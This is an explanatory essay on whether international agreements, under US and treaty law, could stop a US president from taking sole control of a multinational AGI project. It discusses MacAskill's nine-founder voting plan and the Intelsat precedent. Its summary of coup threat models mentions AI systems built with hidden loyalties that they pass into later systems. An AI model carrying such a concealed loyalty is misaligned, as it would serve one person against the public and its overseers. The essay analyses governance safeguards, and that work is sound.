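# Can agreements with allies limit a US president's control of a joint AGI project?

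## How the United States enters and leaves international agreements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work that people can do. Some researchers have proposed that the United States build it through a joint AGI project, which several governments would fund and oversee. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes one such plan in *An international project to develop AGI*. The founding members, which would set up the project and hold special voting rights, would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the supply of semiconductors: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

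Suppose a joint AGI project has run for several years, most of its computers are in the United States, and it is close to a working system. Under the agreement, no member may use the system without the votes of some of the others. A new president wants the United States, and in practice the White House, to control it alone. The most direct step is a letter telling the other governments that the United States is leaving the agreement.

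People who favour a joint project fear that AGI could let a leader act against the wishes of a country. A leader who wants to do this normally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to carry out orders, officials to process them and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse. AGI could do their work instead, so a leader who commanded it would need far less cooperation. Allied governments with votes over the system might restore some of this restraint. How much they could restore depends on how firmly the agreement binds the president, which depends partly on what kind of agreement it is.

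### The forms an agreement can take

In US law, the word "treaty" generally means an agreement that has received the Senate's consent, as Mulligan explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a guide for Congress. The word is broader in international law, where it covers any binding agreement between states.

An Article II treaty is named after the part of the Constitution that sets out the procedure. The executive branch negotiates and signs a text, two thirds of the senators present consent to it, and the president then ratifies it. The Senate may attach conditions to its consent, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. The United States joined the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded the NATO alliance, this way. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, reports in *The North Atlantic Treaty* (2025) that the Senate consented on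 21 July 1949 and the United States joined four days later.

A congressional-executive agreement is based on an ordinary Act of Congress, which must pass both the House and the Senate but does not need a two-thirds vote in either. Congress can approve a finished text, or it can pass a law in advance that lets the executive branch conclude agreements of a certain type. The best-known congressional-executive agreement is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The CLOUD Act of 2018 gave advance approval for data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments.

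A sole executive agreement needs only the president's approval. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was one. Such agreements rest on the president's own constitutional power, and their legal basis is strongest on subjects that belong to the president alone, such as recognizing a foreign government. Mulligan considers it unclear whether courts would give effect to a sole executive agreement if Congress opposed it and the president's authority to make it was doubtful. A joint AGI project would need public money and would affect foreign commerce and the armed forces. The Constitution gives Congress powers over all of these, so a sole executive agreement would be an uncertain legal basis for the project.

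A president can also make an executive agreement to carry out an earlier treaty. The United States acquired its naval base at Guantanamo Bay this way. Governments could in principle use such an agreement to attach an AGI project to an existing alliance, though senators have sometimes objected that a treaty did not authorise what a president claimed it did.

Finally, governments can make political commitments that are not legally binding, such as the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 countries made promises about borders, human rights and economic cooperation. Presidents claim the power to make such commitments without Congress, and Congress has long disputed how far that power goes. Since September 2023, a statute has required the executive branch to report the more significant ones to Congress, but it exempts those that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces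 or the intelligence agencies. A joint AGI project under military management could therefore begin with a political commitment that this statute would not require the president to report to Congress.

Article II treaties make up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to scholars cited in the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Most of the rest are congressional-executive agreements that Congress authorised in advance.

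No court has settled which subjects require which form. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court called the matter a political question, meaning one that courts leave to the elected branches. In practice, mutual defence pacts and arms control agreements have usually been Article II treaties, although Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons through ordinary legislation. A 1961 statute, as amended, generally bars the executive branch from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except under a treaty or further legislation. If membership of a joint AGI project meant giving up a separate American military programme, that statute might rule out a sole executive agreement.

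### Leaving under international law

When a president gives notice of withdrawal from an international agreement, international law determines whether the United States has left in a permitted way, and American law determines whether the president had the authority to make that decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), international law generally allows a head of state to withdraw a country from a treaty if the treaty permits withdrawal and the head of state follows the specified process. Other governments do not have to check whether Congress agreed.

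An action can be valid under international law but illegal under US law, or the reverse. A president could send NATO's members a withdrawal notice that appears valid but violates Section 1250A, the 2023 statute that forbids a president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of Congress or the Senate. Congress can also pass a law that American courts will apply even though it puts the country in breach of its international commitments.

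The main international rules on leaving treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The text printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law "whatever its particular designation". An agreement can therefore meet this definition regardless of how US law classifies it, so a sole executive agreement with Japan is as much a treaty as one that 67 senators approved.

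The United States has never ratified the Convention. Mulligan reports that American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat it, on many matters, as a statement of customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal obligation. The Senate has been less willing to treat it this way. The lawyer Stephen Rademaker told a Senate committee in 2016 that, in the Senate's opinion, the Convention departs from custom in important respects. An ally that cited the Convention against the United States would be relying on rules that presidents have mostly accepted but the country has not ratified.

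Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The North Atlantic Treaty has a typical exit clause, under which a member's departure takes effect one year after it gives notice. Until then the member remains bound by the treaty, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows it to revoke the notice. A year is a long time in AI development, so the length of the notice period could matter much more to a joint AGI project than to a defensive alliance.

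Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless it establishes that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting the exit clause from a treaty on a joint AGI project would probably do little to keep a US president from leaving, however. According to the Congressional Research Service, over the twentieth century presidents came to end treaties on their own authority whether or not the text contained such a clause.

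Article 60 lets states suspend or end a treaty when another party commits a "material" breach, which means either a repudiation that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has several parties, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either with the offender only or among all parties. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any innocent party may suspend its own performance.

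Suppose the president in the opening example takes sole possession of the model weights without sending the letter. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Taking them would very probably be a material breach. Article 60 would then release the allies from their own duties, so the Netherlands, for example, could stop delivering chipmaking equipment it had promised to the project. That would put some pressure on the president if the project still needed the equipment, but much less if training had finished.

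A president might instead argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows that argument only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they have yet to perform. The arrival of AGI would hardly count as unforeseen under an agreement to build it. A rival country's sudden lead might better meet these conditions.

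Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw only from a whole treaty unless the treaty allows partial withdrawal, so the United States could not stop honoring the allies' votes and keep its claim on their chips. Under Article 70, withdrawal ends a state's future duties but preserves the rights and legal situations already created by carrying out the treaty. If the allies had received copies of the model weights under the agreement before the president withdrew, the withdrawal alone would probably not oblige them to return the copies.

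### When an agreement is law in American courts

An international commitment can bind the United States without being enforceable in American courts. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could ask them to notify the Mexican consulate, although a treaty on consular relations required them to tell him. Mexico took his case and others to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague, which held in 2004 that 51 named Mexicans were entitled to have American courts review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush declared in a February 2005 memorandum that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A week later, his administration gave notice that the United States was leaving the protocol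 under which Mexico had sued. The Texas courts refused to reopen Medellín's case.

Six of the nine justices sided with Texas. Nobody disputed that the international court's judgment bound the United States under international law. But the Court distinguished self-executing treaties, which become federal law as soon as the country ratifies them, from non-self-executing ones, which do not become federal law until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. Congress had not acted, so no federal law required Texas to comply, and the president could not create one by memorandum.

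The doctrine that kept Bush from making a state comply with a treaty obligation would also help a president who wanted to break one. If the founding agreement of a joint AGI project is not self-executing, its clause on allied votes is an obligation to the allies, but a US court would not order a president to respect it. Drafters could try to write the clause so that it takes effect without further legislation. However, *Foreign Treaties in the Federal Courts*, a history from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, reports that the Senate has frequently declared the treaties it approves to be non-self-executing since the 1970s. Courts also treat any treaty provision that requires spending as non-self-executing, because only Congress can appropriate money. Even a self-executing treaty does not ordinarily give private persons a right to sue, as the Supreme Court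 noted in *Medellín*. An implementing statute would be more reliable, and a project that needs billions of dollars for computers would have to go to Congress anyway.

### How Congress can override a treaty

Involving Congress carries a risk for the allies, because Congress can also undo commitments. If a court cannot reconcile a federal statute with a self-executing treaty, the later of the two prevails. Judges apply this later-in-time rule with some reluctance, and first look for a reading of the statute that does not conflict with the treaty.

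The Chinese immigration cases of the 1880s show both halves of the rule. An 1880 treaty let Chinese labourers already in the United States leave and return freely. In 1884 Congress made a certificate the only acceptable proof of the right to return. Chew Heong had left after the treaty took effect but before any certificates existed, and the Supreme Court held that Congress could not have meant the requirement to apply to someone in his position. In 1888 Congress rejected the treaty and cancelled every certificate. The Court could not reconcile this statute with the treaty, and in 1889 it enforced the statute against a returning labourer who held a certificate.

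Under the same rule, a new treaty can in theory displace an old statute. The Federal Judicial Center finds only one case in which the Supreme Court reached that result, a 1933 dispute over a British ship carrying liquor, and the government's own lawyer had asked for it. An Article II treaty on AGI would therefore be an unreliable way to override existing laws, but a later Act that put the project's computers under exclusive American control would override the treaty in any US court if the Act were clear enough.

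Such an Act would not take the United States out of the agreement. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from citing its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty, so the allies could still treat the country as in breach. Ending the international commitment requires notice to the other parties, which the president sends. Congress has purported to end treaties directly only once, in 1798, when it declared by statute that four treaties with France no longer bound the country. Many later commentators regard that as an anomaly, and some explain it as part of the limited war that Congress was then authorising against France.

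A president's withdrawal from an agreement does not repeal statutes. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the United States left NATO, the laws that refer to the alliance would stay in force until Congress changed them. The same would presumably hold for a law that funded a joint AGI project and set conditions on its use, unless Congress had written those conditions to lapse with the agreement.

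### The Constitution's silence on exit

The Constitution gives the president power to make treaties, "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". It has no rule on who may end a treaty, and no provisions on making or ending executive agreements. The delegates who drafted the text in 1787 seem to have spent little time directly discussing who could end a treaty, and the question was causing uncertainty within a few years. In 1791 James Madison wondered in a letter whether the president and the Senate could annul a treaty with Great Britain or whether the whole legislature had to take part. He did not mention the possibility of a president acting alone.

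Justia's constitutional commentary, *Interpretation and Termination of Treaties as International Compacts*, acknowledges reasonable arguments for giving the power to end a treaty to the president, to the president and the Senate together, or to Congress. In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), Koh proposes that the process for leaving an agreement should mirror the process for entering it. Under this rule, a president could leave a genuine sole executive agreement alone, but would need Congress to take part in leaving an agreement it had helped to make. If he is right, the legal form that the founders of a joint AGI project choose would largely determine how hard it is to leave. The Supreme Court has not adopted his principle or any other. Its only case on the question, *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), ended in dismissal without a ruling on who holds the power.

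## The case for allies as a check: proposals for a shared AGI project

Supporters of a joint AGI project rely less on American courts than on the number of people who would have to agree before AGI could serve one leader. They argue that if several other democracies have votes on how the project trains the system and who may use it, a president who wants to misuse it has to persuade, deceive or openly defy them.

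The idea has some support in the AI industry. In an interview reported in The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was concerned that a single government could abuse the technology. He was open to "some kind of joint governance" by the right coalition of elected governments, but unsure about handing them control.

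### Why several governments might be safer than one

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. One method is to replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI. The people who build an AI system could also give it a hidden loyalty, which it could then build into later systems. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into other computers. All of this is easier when few people can monitor or stop an AI project.

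Davidson and colleagues therefore want to spread decisions more widely, including between countries. Governments could do this through agreements like the Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons development during the Second World War. They could also do it without a treaty, by supporting AI developers and chip production in several countries. Some AI systems may be so good at strategic planning that releasing them to the public would be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing even these with foreign governments, auditors and all the domestic political parties, so that nobody gains an overwhelming advantage.

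According to the report, a powerful leader could remove many such protections on the way to seizing power. But leaders might consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, and protections could prevent one. This is probably the best reason to give allies a role. Allied votes might not stop a determined president who already has an obedient AGI, but they could matter years earlier, when the project decides how to train the system, who may inspect it and which orders it should refuse. A later president would then inherit a system that several governments had designed not to be loyal to any one person.

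However, the same report advises against putting all advanced AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Outsiders would find it hard to check a single project for hidden loyalties, because nobody else would have comparable expertise. A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best systems, and the government would depend on one supplier. If a country centralises anyway, the report recommends oversight by legislative committees and courts, and "ideally by allied nations". A joint project that replaced several competing American companies could therefore add oversight by allies but remove the domestic check that competition between those companies provides.

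The philosopher William MacAskill is more favourable to a single project if several democracies govern it. He gives two reasons in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which sets out the plan with nine founding members. First, each country would fear losing power to the others and would demand checks before joining. Second, few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want it than a leader picked at random.

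MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that if AI systems rapidly improve themselves, the first project to build AGI could gain enough power to become a de facto world government. They add that the project's board would decide which values and instructions the AGI follows, and so would also control the project's later systems.

They illustrate the benefit of a coalition with a simple model. Suppose that each leader of a democracy independently has a 20 percent chance of wanting autocracy, and that *n* leaders would have to cooperate to impose it. The chance that all of them want it is 0.2 to the power of *n*, which is 20 percent with one leader and 0.16 percent with four.

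MacAskill's plan would require six of the nine founders to approve major decisions, so a US president would need the support of at least five of the eight allies. On the same assumptions, the chance that the president and at least five allied leaders all want autocracy is about 0.2 percent.

These numbers hold only if the leaders' ambitions are independent of one another. In practice, similar political movements often rise in several democracies at once. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter on the post, objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, and that governance should withstand several related failures. The model also counts only leaders who want autocracy, but an allied leader might vote with the president for fear of losing American military protection. The result also depends on the president obeying the vote. If the president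 can ignore it, only the president has to want autocracy, and the risk is 20 percent again.

### A project with nine founders

MacAskill's plan includes the five English-speaking founders because they already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four because their role in chip production gives them bargaining power. Taiwan also makes essential chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. He acknowledges that this group would leave most of the world's population unrepresented.

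Members would pay for the project and share its profits in proportion to their investment. They could also buy advanced chips. In return, they would agree not to train large AI models elsewhere without the project's approval. Non-members that accepted the same limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose access to AI-related trade.

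The project would hire one or more companies to build the AGI. Its founding treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that allies would have a say in only a few decisions and the United States would run the project day to day, making the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic. MacAskill gives the United States a majority of the votes because he assumes that the project needs American participation and that the country would not accept less influence. He expects Washington to gain from shared costs, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips.

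MacAskill is tentative about all of this, and Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work. In a footnote to its newsletter version, Forethought notes that he has become more hesitant about an international project. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress will be less explosive than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe.

### What the votes would allow

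Each country's voting power in the project would depend on its share of ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent and the eight other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States could pass any of them alone, and since everyone else would hold at most 48 percent, nothing could pass without it. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members. In the draft treaty that MacAskill appended to the plan, they include:

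- which company builds the AGI, and who may hold and sell the project's intellectual property;
- limits on the AGI's instructions, for example to keep it from being loyal to one country or person;
- when to deploy a model and when to release its weights;
- whether to turn away a country that wants to join, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty, and enforcement of the project's agreements.

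The list has important gaps. It does not clearly cover use of a model inside the project before deployment, although Davidson and colleagues warn that systems in internal use could already pose a serious risk of a coup. It also omits approval for a member to train a large model of its own, so under the draft the United States could apparently use its 52 percent to approve a separate American model. The remaining safeguard is that the member must accept oversight to verify that its model could not automate much AI research.

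The effect of the two-thirds rule for major decisions depends on whose shares count. MacAskill does not make clear whether countries in good standing that have not joined could vote with their 10 percent. The shares for sale would carry no votes until a country bought them. The table shows what the United States would need in different cases.

| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share of votes | Further votes the US needs |
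|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders' shares and the 23 percent for sale, all bought by countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders' shares and the 10 percent for countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If the holders of all 100 shares voted, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The eight allies together have just enough shares to supply them, but countries outside the founding group could also do so. For example, China could join as a non-founding member and buy 15 percent. The United States and China would then have 67 percent, enough to meet the two-thirds rule even if every other founder opposed them.

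If only the founders' shares voted, the United States would hold 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and would meet the two-thirds rule alone. It could do so as long as no more than 78 votes counted in total, which would probably be the case in the project's early years, before it had sold many shares to other countries. That period could last longer if companies bought most of the shares, because company shares carry no votes. Some of the most important decisions, such as who builds the AGI and what limits to place on its instructions, would also come early.

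The allies' influence would therefore come mainly from the other requirement, that six of the nine founders agree. Each founder would have one vote however many shares it owns, so New Zealand's vote would count as much as Japan's. The United States would need the support of five of the eight allies. Any four allies could block a major decision, although together they would own, on average, only about 7.5 percent of the project.

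MacAskill's draft treaty omits this requirement, and a major decision needs only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, since he presents the draft as a more detailed version of the same plan. But if governments signed it as written, the United States could amend the treaty and decide when to deploy the AGI without any other country's vote, for as long as it held two thirds of the total.

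Even with the founders' rule restored, the allies could not outvote the United States on enforcement. Enforcement is a major decision, so it needs two thirds of the votes, and the other members would never have more than 48 percent. A treaty could suspend the vote of a member accused of a violation, but the draft has no such provision. The allies could refuse a president permission to deploy a system, but they could not vote through a punishment if the president deployed it anyway, so the plan also includes physical measures, such as kill switches in the data centres and encrypted model weights split among the founders.

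The draft also has no clause on withdrawal. As with other treaties, the omission would probably not stop a president from leaving the project, but it would make the consequences unclear. The project would own the AGI, but half its computing power would be on American territory, and the draft has no rules for dividing the equipment or shares if the United States left.

### The example of Intelsat

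MacAskill based his plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He and Rose Hadshar describe its early history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

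Each country's votes depended on its estimated use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. A limit on the votes of new members kept the American share from ever falling below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without the United States. However, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so some of the additional votes had to come from Europe.

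On some of these matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia could then provide the necessary votes, so European governments could delay a decision that those three allies and Washington supported, but not block it permanently.

Intelsat's rule protected the allies better than the two-thirds rule in MacAskill's draft, because it counted their votes separately from the American ones. The United States would have needed allied votes even if its share had risen to 78 percent. A treaty on a joint AGI project could use the same method, for example by requiring the American votes plus most of the other founders' votes.

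Intelsat succeeded in its main task, launching its first satellite in 1965 and covering every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States kept its promise to negotiate a permanent arrangement. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, its share of the vote could not exceed 40 percent, however much it used the system, and COMSAT was to hand over management by 1979.

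This history is good evidence that the United States can agree to share control of an important technology in which it leads, and later accept a smaller share. Forethought finds that the country could have built a satellite system alone and was under no strong foreign pressure to cooperate. The United States cooperated largely for its own purposes, which were to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to keep the telephone company AT&T from having a monopoly.

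There is much less evidence that Intelsat's rules could restrain a president who wanted to break them. The members made most decisions unanimously, and Forethought's account includes no case in which allied votes stopped a president from doing something important. The American military had its own classified satellites, so military communications were not at stake when a president disliked a decision at Intelsat. An AGI project, by contrast, might control the most important military technology in the world.

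The timing could also be less favourable to the allies than it was in 1964. Everyone who negotiated the 1964 agreements expected the American technological lead to shrink, so European governments could accept a weak position at first and expect better terms later. AGI could instead widen the American lead. MacAskill's plan allows up to five years after AGI is developed to reach a permanent agreement, and by then the United States might be far stronger than when it joined. But the allies begin with more bargaining power than they had in 1964, because the United States relies on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its chips. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

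### Global projects and projects without the United States

Earlier proposals for an international project were more concerned with losing control of AI than with restraining a president. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a worldwide ban on all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of the institution's AI among themselves. The paper leaves aside whether governments would accept the ban.

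*Taking control* (2023) develops the same idea. It adds a global limit on computing power and describes closed facilities, an isolated computer network and security clearances for staff. According to the proposal, the consortium would study how to control very capable AI without racing against competitors, and would allow the world democratic oversight of the technology. But a worldwide monopoly would make a takeover of the project more dangerous, because a leader who seized it would face no rival developer. MacAskill's plan carries some of the same risk, because he also wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly.

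A more recent version of the idea would limit AI development first and start the shared project later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers when governments might end an agreement restricting advanced AI, and one possible condition is the creation of a global development project. The paper warns that if a particular state had to join the project before the limits could end, that state would have considerable influence over how long they lasted. If the United States were that state, a president could prolong the limits by refusing to join.

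Other proposals would give allies an AI system of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources but not enough to keep up with the leading developers alone. The memo's 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It does not list the members, but the partnership would exclude the United States and China, and many of the facilities it would use are in the European Union.

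The memo estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Bridge powers would combine their computers, researchers and specialised data to train models that none of them could afford alone. The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them work in the United States, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

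Member governments would oversee the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, while its managers ran it with considerable independence. Abecassis and colleagues leave the voting rules to the founders. They argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology from others.

Such a partnership could give allies an alternative to an American AGI, one that a president could not shut down by leaving an agreement. It would not give them a vote on how a president uses the American AGI. The memo also acknowledges that the partnership would need chips from American companies, at least at first, so Washington could still put pressure on it.

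The case for a separate project became stronger in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its leading models. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced that it was extending access to its most advanced model to institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing a new model, and later lifted both restrictions. Foreign customers had no say in either decision. A joint project might have given their governments a say, although the cut-off also suggests how an administration might treat its partners when it sees a security risk.

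Winter-Levy treats joint development of advanced models as one of several options for these countries. Winter-Levy puts more weight on control of essential parts of the AI supply chain, which would be valuable in almost every scenario in the article.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, responded to the June restrictions with a much more expensive plan than the Blueprint. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious attempt to match the leading American companies would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. The European Union, Canada and Australia would begin the project, with an open invitation to the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Leicht has long been sceptical of such projects, and he writes that readers can take his essay either as a plan or as a demonstration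 that the idea would never work.

He expects the United States to try to break up the coalition by offering individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls. To discourage them from leaving, he would have each member commit most of its money, staff and infrastructure in advance, and members that left early would lose that initial investment.

Leicht doubts that the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a project that Washington opposed, partly because they need American security guarantees. All three would be founding members in MacAskill's plan, under which a president would need five allies to agree to a major decision. If those three gave in to American pressure, the president would need only two of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Germany.

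## The case that a president can leave at will

MacAskill's plan works only while the United States stays in the agreement. The executive branch's view is that the president alone decides whether it stays. The fullest statements of this view come from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the Justice Department that advises the president and federal agencies on the law. By custom its opinions bind the executive branch, but courts and Congress are free to disagree.

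According to the Congressional Research Service, most legal scholars accept a moderate version of this view. They generally think a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the treaty or other international law permits it and Congress has not expressly forbidden it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) now goes further and claims that Congress cannot forbid it.

### The constitutional argument

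The Constitution gives the president the "executive Power" and the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018), this duty includes carrying out treaties, which includes using their exit clauses. Senators who consent to a treaty consent to all its terms. If one of those terms allows exit on six months' notice, the president may use it without asking them again.

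OLC also relies on the president's role in speaking for the nation abroad. It cites John Marshall, the future chief justice, who told the House of Representatives in 1800 that the president was the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations. International practice is consistent with this view, since a notice of withdrawal normally comes from a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister. But scholars on both sides generally agree that the president delivers the notice, and disagree about who decides to send it. Congress could decide to withdraw and leave the president to deliver the notice, as it sometimes did in the nineteenth century.

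OLC also compares ending a treaty to dismissing an official. The same clause of the Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make treaties and to appoint cabinet secretaries, but the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary alone. OLC reasons that the Senate's role in making treaties likewise gives it no role in ending them.

Opponents compare treaties to federal statutes instead, because the Constitution makes both part of the "supreme Law of the Land". Thomas Jefferson concluded in 1801 that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty, as with a statute. Defenders of presidential power answer that the clause was meant to put treaties and statutes above state law, and that the two differ in other ways. For example, Congress can pass a statute over the president's veto, but a treaty can't be made unless the president takes the last step of ratifying it.

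This answer shows that a treaty is not simply a statute, but not that the president may end one alone. The Constitution's text does not settle the question, so both sides rely heavily on what presidents and Congress have done since.

### From shared control to unilateral exit

The disagreement dates to 1793, when George Washington declared the United States neutral in France's war with Great Britain, although the country had a treaty of alliance with France. Alexander Hamilton defended him by arguing that a president acting alone could suspend a treaty. James Madison replied that a president had no more right to suspend a treaty than to suspend any other law.

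For most of the nineteenth century, practice was closer to Madison's view. After Congress cancelled the French treaties in 1798, the next clear case came in 1846, when President Polk asked Congress for authority to end a treaty with Great Britain on the Oregon territory. Congress authorised him to do so "at his discretion". His secretary of state told the American envoy in London that Congress had expressed its will and that the president had a duty to conform. In 1855 the Senate alone authorised President Pierce to end a navigation treaty with Denmark.

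Presidents sometimes acted first and obtained approval later. In 1864 Abraham Lincoln gave notice that the United States would leave an agreement with Great Britain that limited armaments on the Great Lakes. Senators argued over whether he had exceeded his powers, and Congress then passed a resolution approving the notice. Lincoln revoked it before it took effect, without asking Congress.

William McKinley was probably the first president to end treaty commitments without any approval from Congress, when he gave notice in 1899 ending parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland. Presidents moved gradually toward acting alone. A 1909 executive branch memorandum still described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method, and in 1911 President Taft asked the Senate to approve his notice ending a commercial treaty with Russia. In 1927 Calvin Coolidge ended an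 anti-smuggling convention with Mexico on his own.

Franklin Roosevelt made unilateral exit much more common. He gave notice that the US would leave a multilateral trade convention in 1933, a commercial treaty with Italy in 1936 and another with Japan in 1939. The Congressional Research Service finds that unilateral exit generally became the norm over the twentieth century. Later examples include John F. Kennedy's exit from a commercial convention with Cuba in 1962, Ronald Reagan's from a treaty of friendship with Nicaragua in 1985 and George W. Bush's from a tax treaty with Sweden in 2007.

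Congress kept some role in ending agreements. It ordered presidents to end treaty provisions in 1883 and 1915, and they complied, but Woodrow Wilson refused a similar order in 1920. In 1986 Congress overrode Reagan's veto of a law that required the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the secretary did so. In all these cases Congress wanted to leave an agreement, but in a dispute over a joint AGI project, it would more likely want to stay in.

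### *Goldwater v. Carter*

The only case on this question to reach the Supreme Court concerned a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. Each government promised to act against an armed attack on the other's territory in the western Pacific. The treaty was to last indefinitely, but either side could end it with a year's notice.

In the 1970s the United States sought closer relations with the communist government in Beijing, which insisted that Washington first end the treaty. Congress passed a law in September 1978 stating its view that the president should consult it before changing policy on the treaty. On 15 December President Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognise Beijing and end the treaty. Eight days later the United States gave Taiwan formal notice that the treaty would expire on 1 January 1980.

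Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the approval of either the Senate or both houses. *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes two rulings by the trial judge. On 6 June 1979 he dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown a concrete injury of their own. He added that the dispute would be ready for a court to decide if Congress took action that fell short of approving Carter's decision.

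Within hours the Senate took up a resolution on the subject. It voted 59 to 35 to replace the text with a declaration that ending any mutual defence treaty required the Senate's approval. But senators could not agree whether the declaration applied to Taiwan or only to future cases, and they never held a final vote. The plaintiffs went back to the judge, who ruled in October that Carter's notice had no effect without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses.

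The appeals court reversed this decision on 30 November. Its majority ruled that Carter had the power to end the treaty, but relied heavily on the facts that the treaty had an exit clause, that the Senate had not reserved a role in ending it when it consented, and that the Senate had taken no final action after Carter gave notice. The court expressly left open whether the Senate could reserve such a role when approving a particular treaty.

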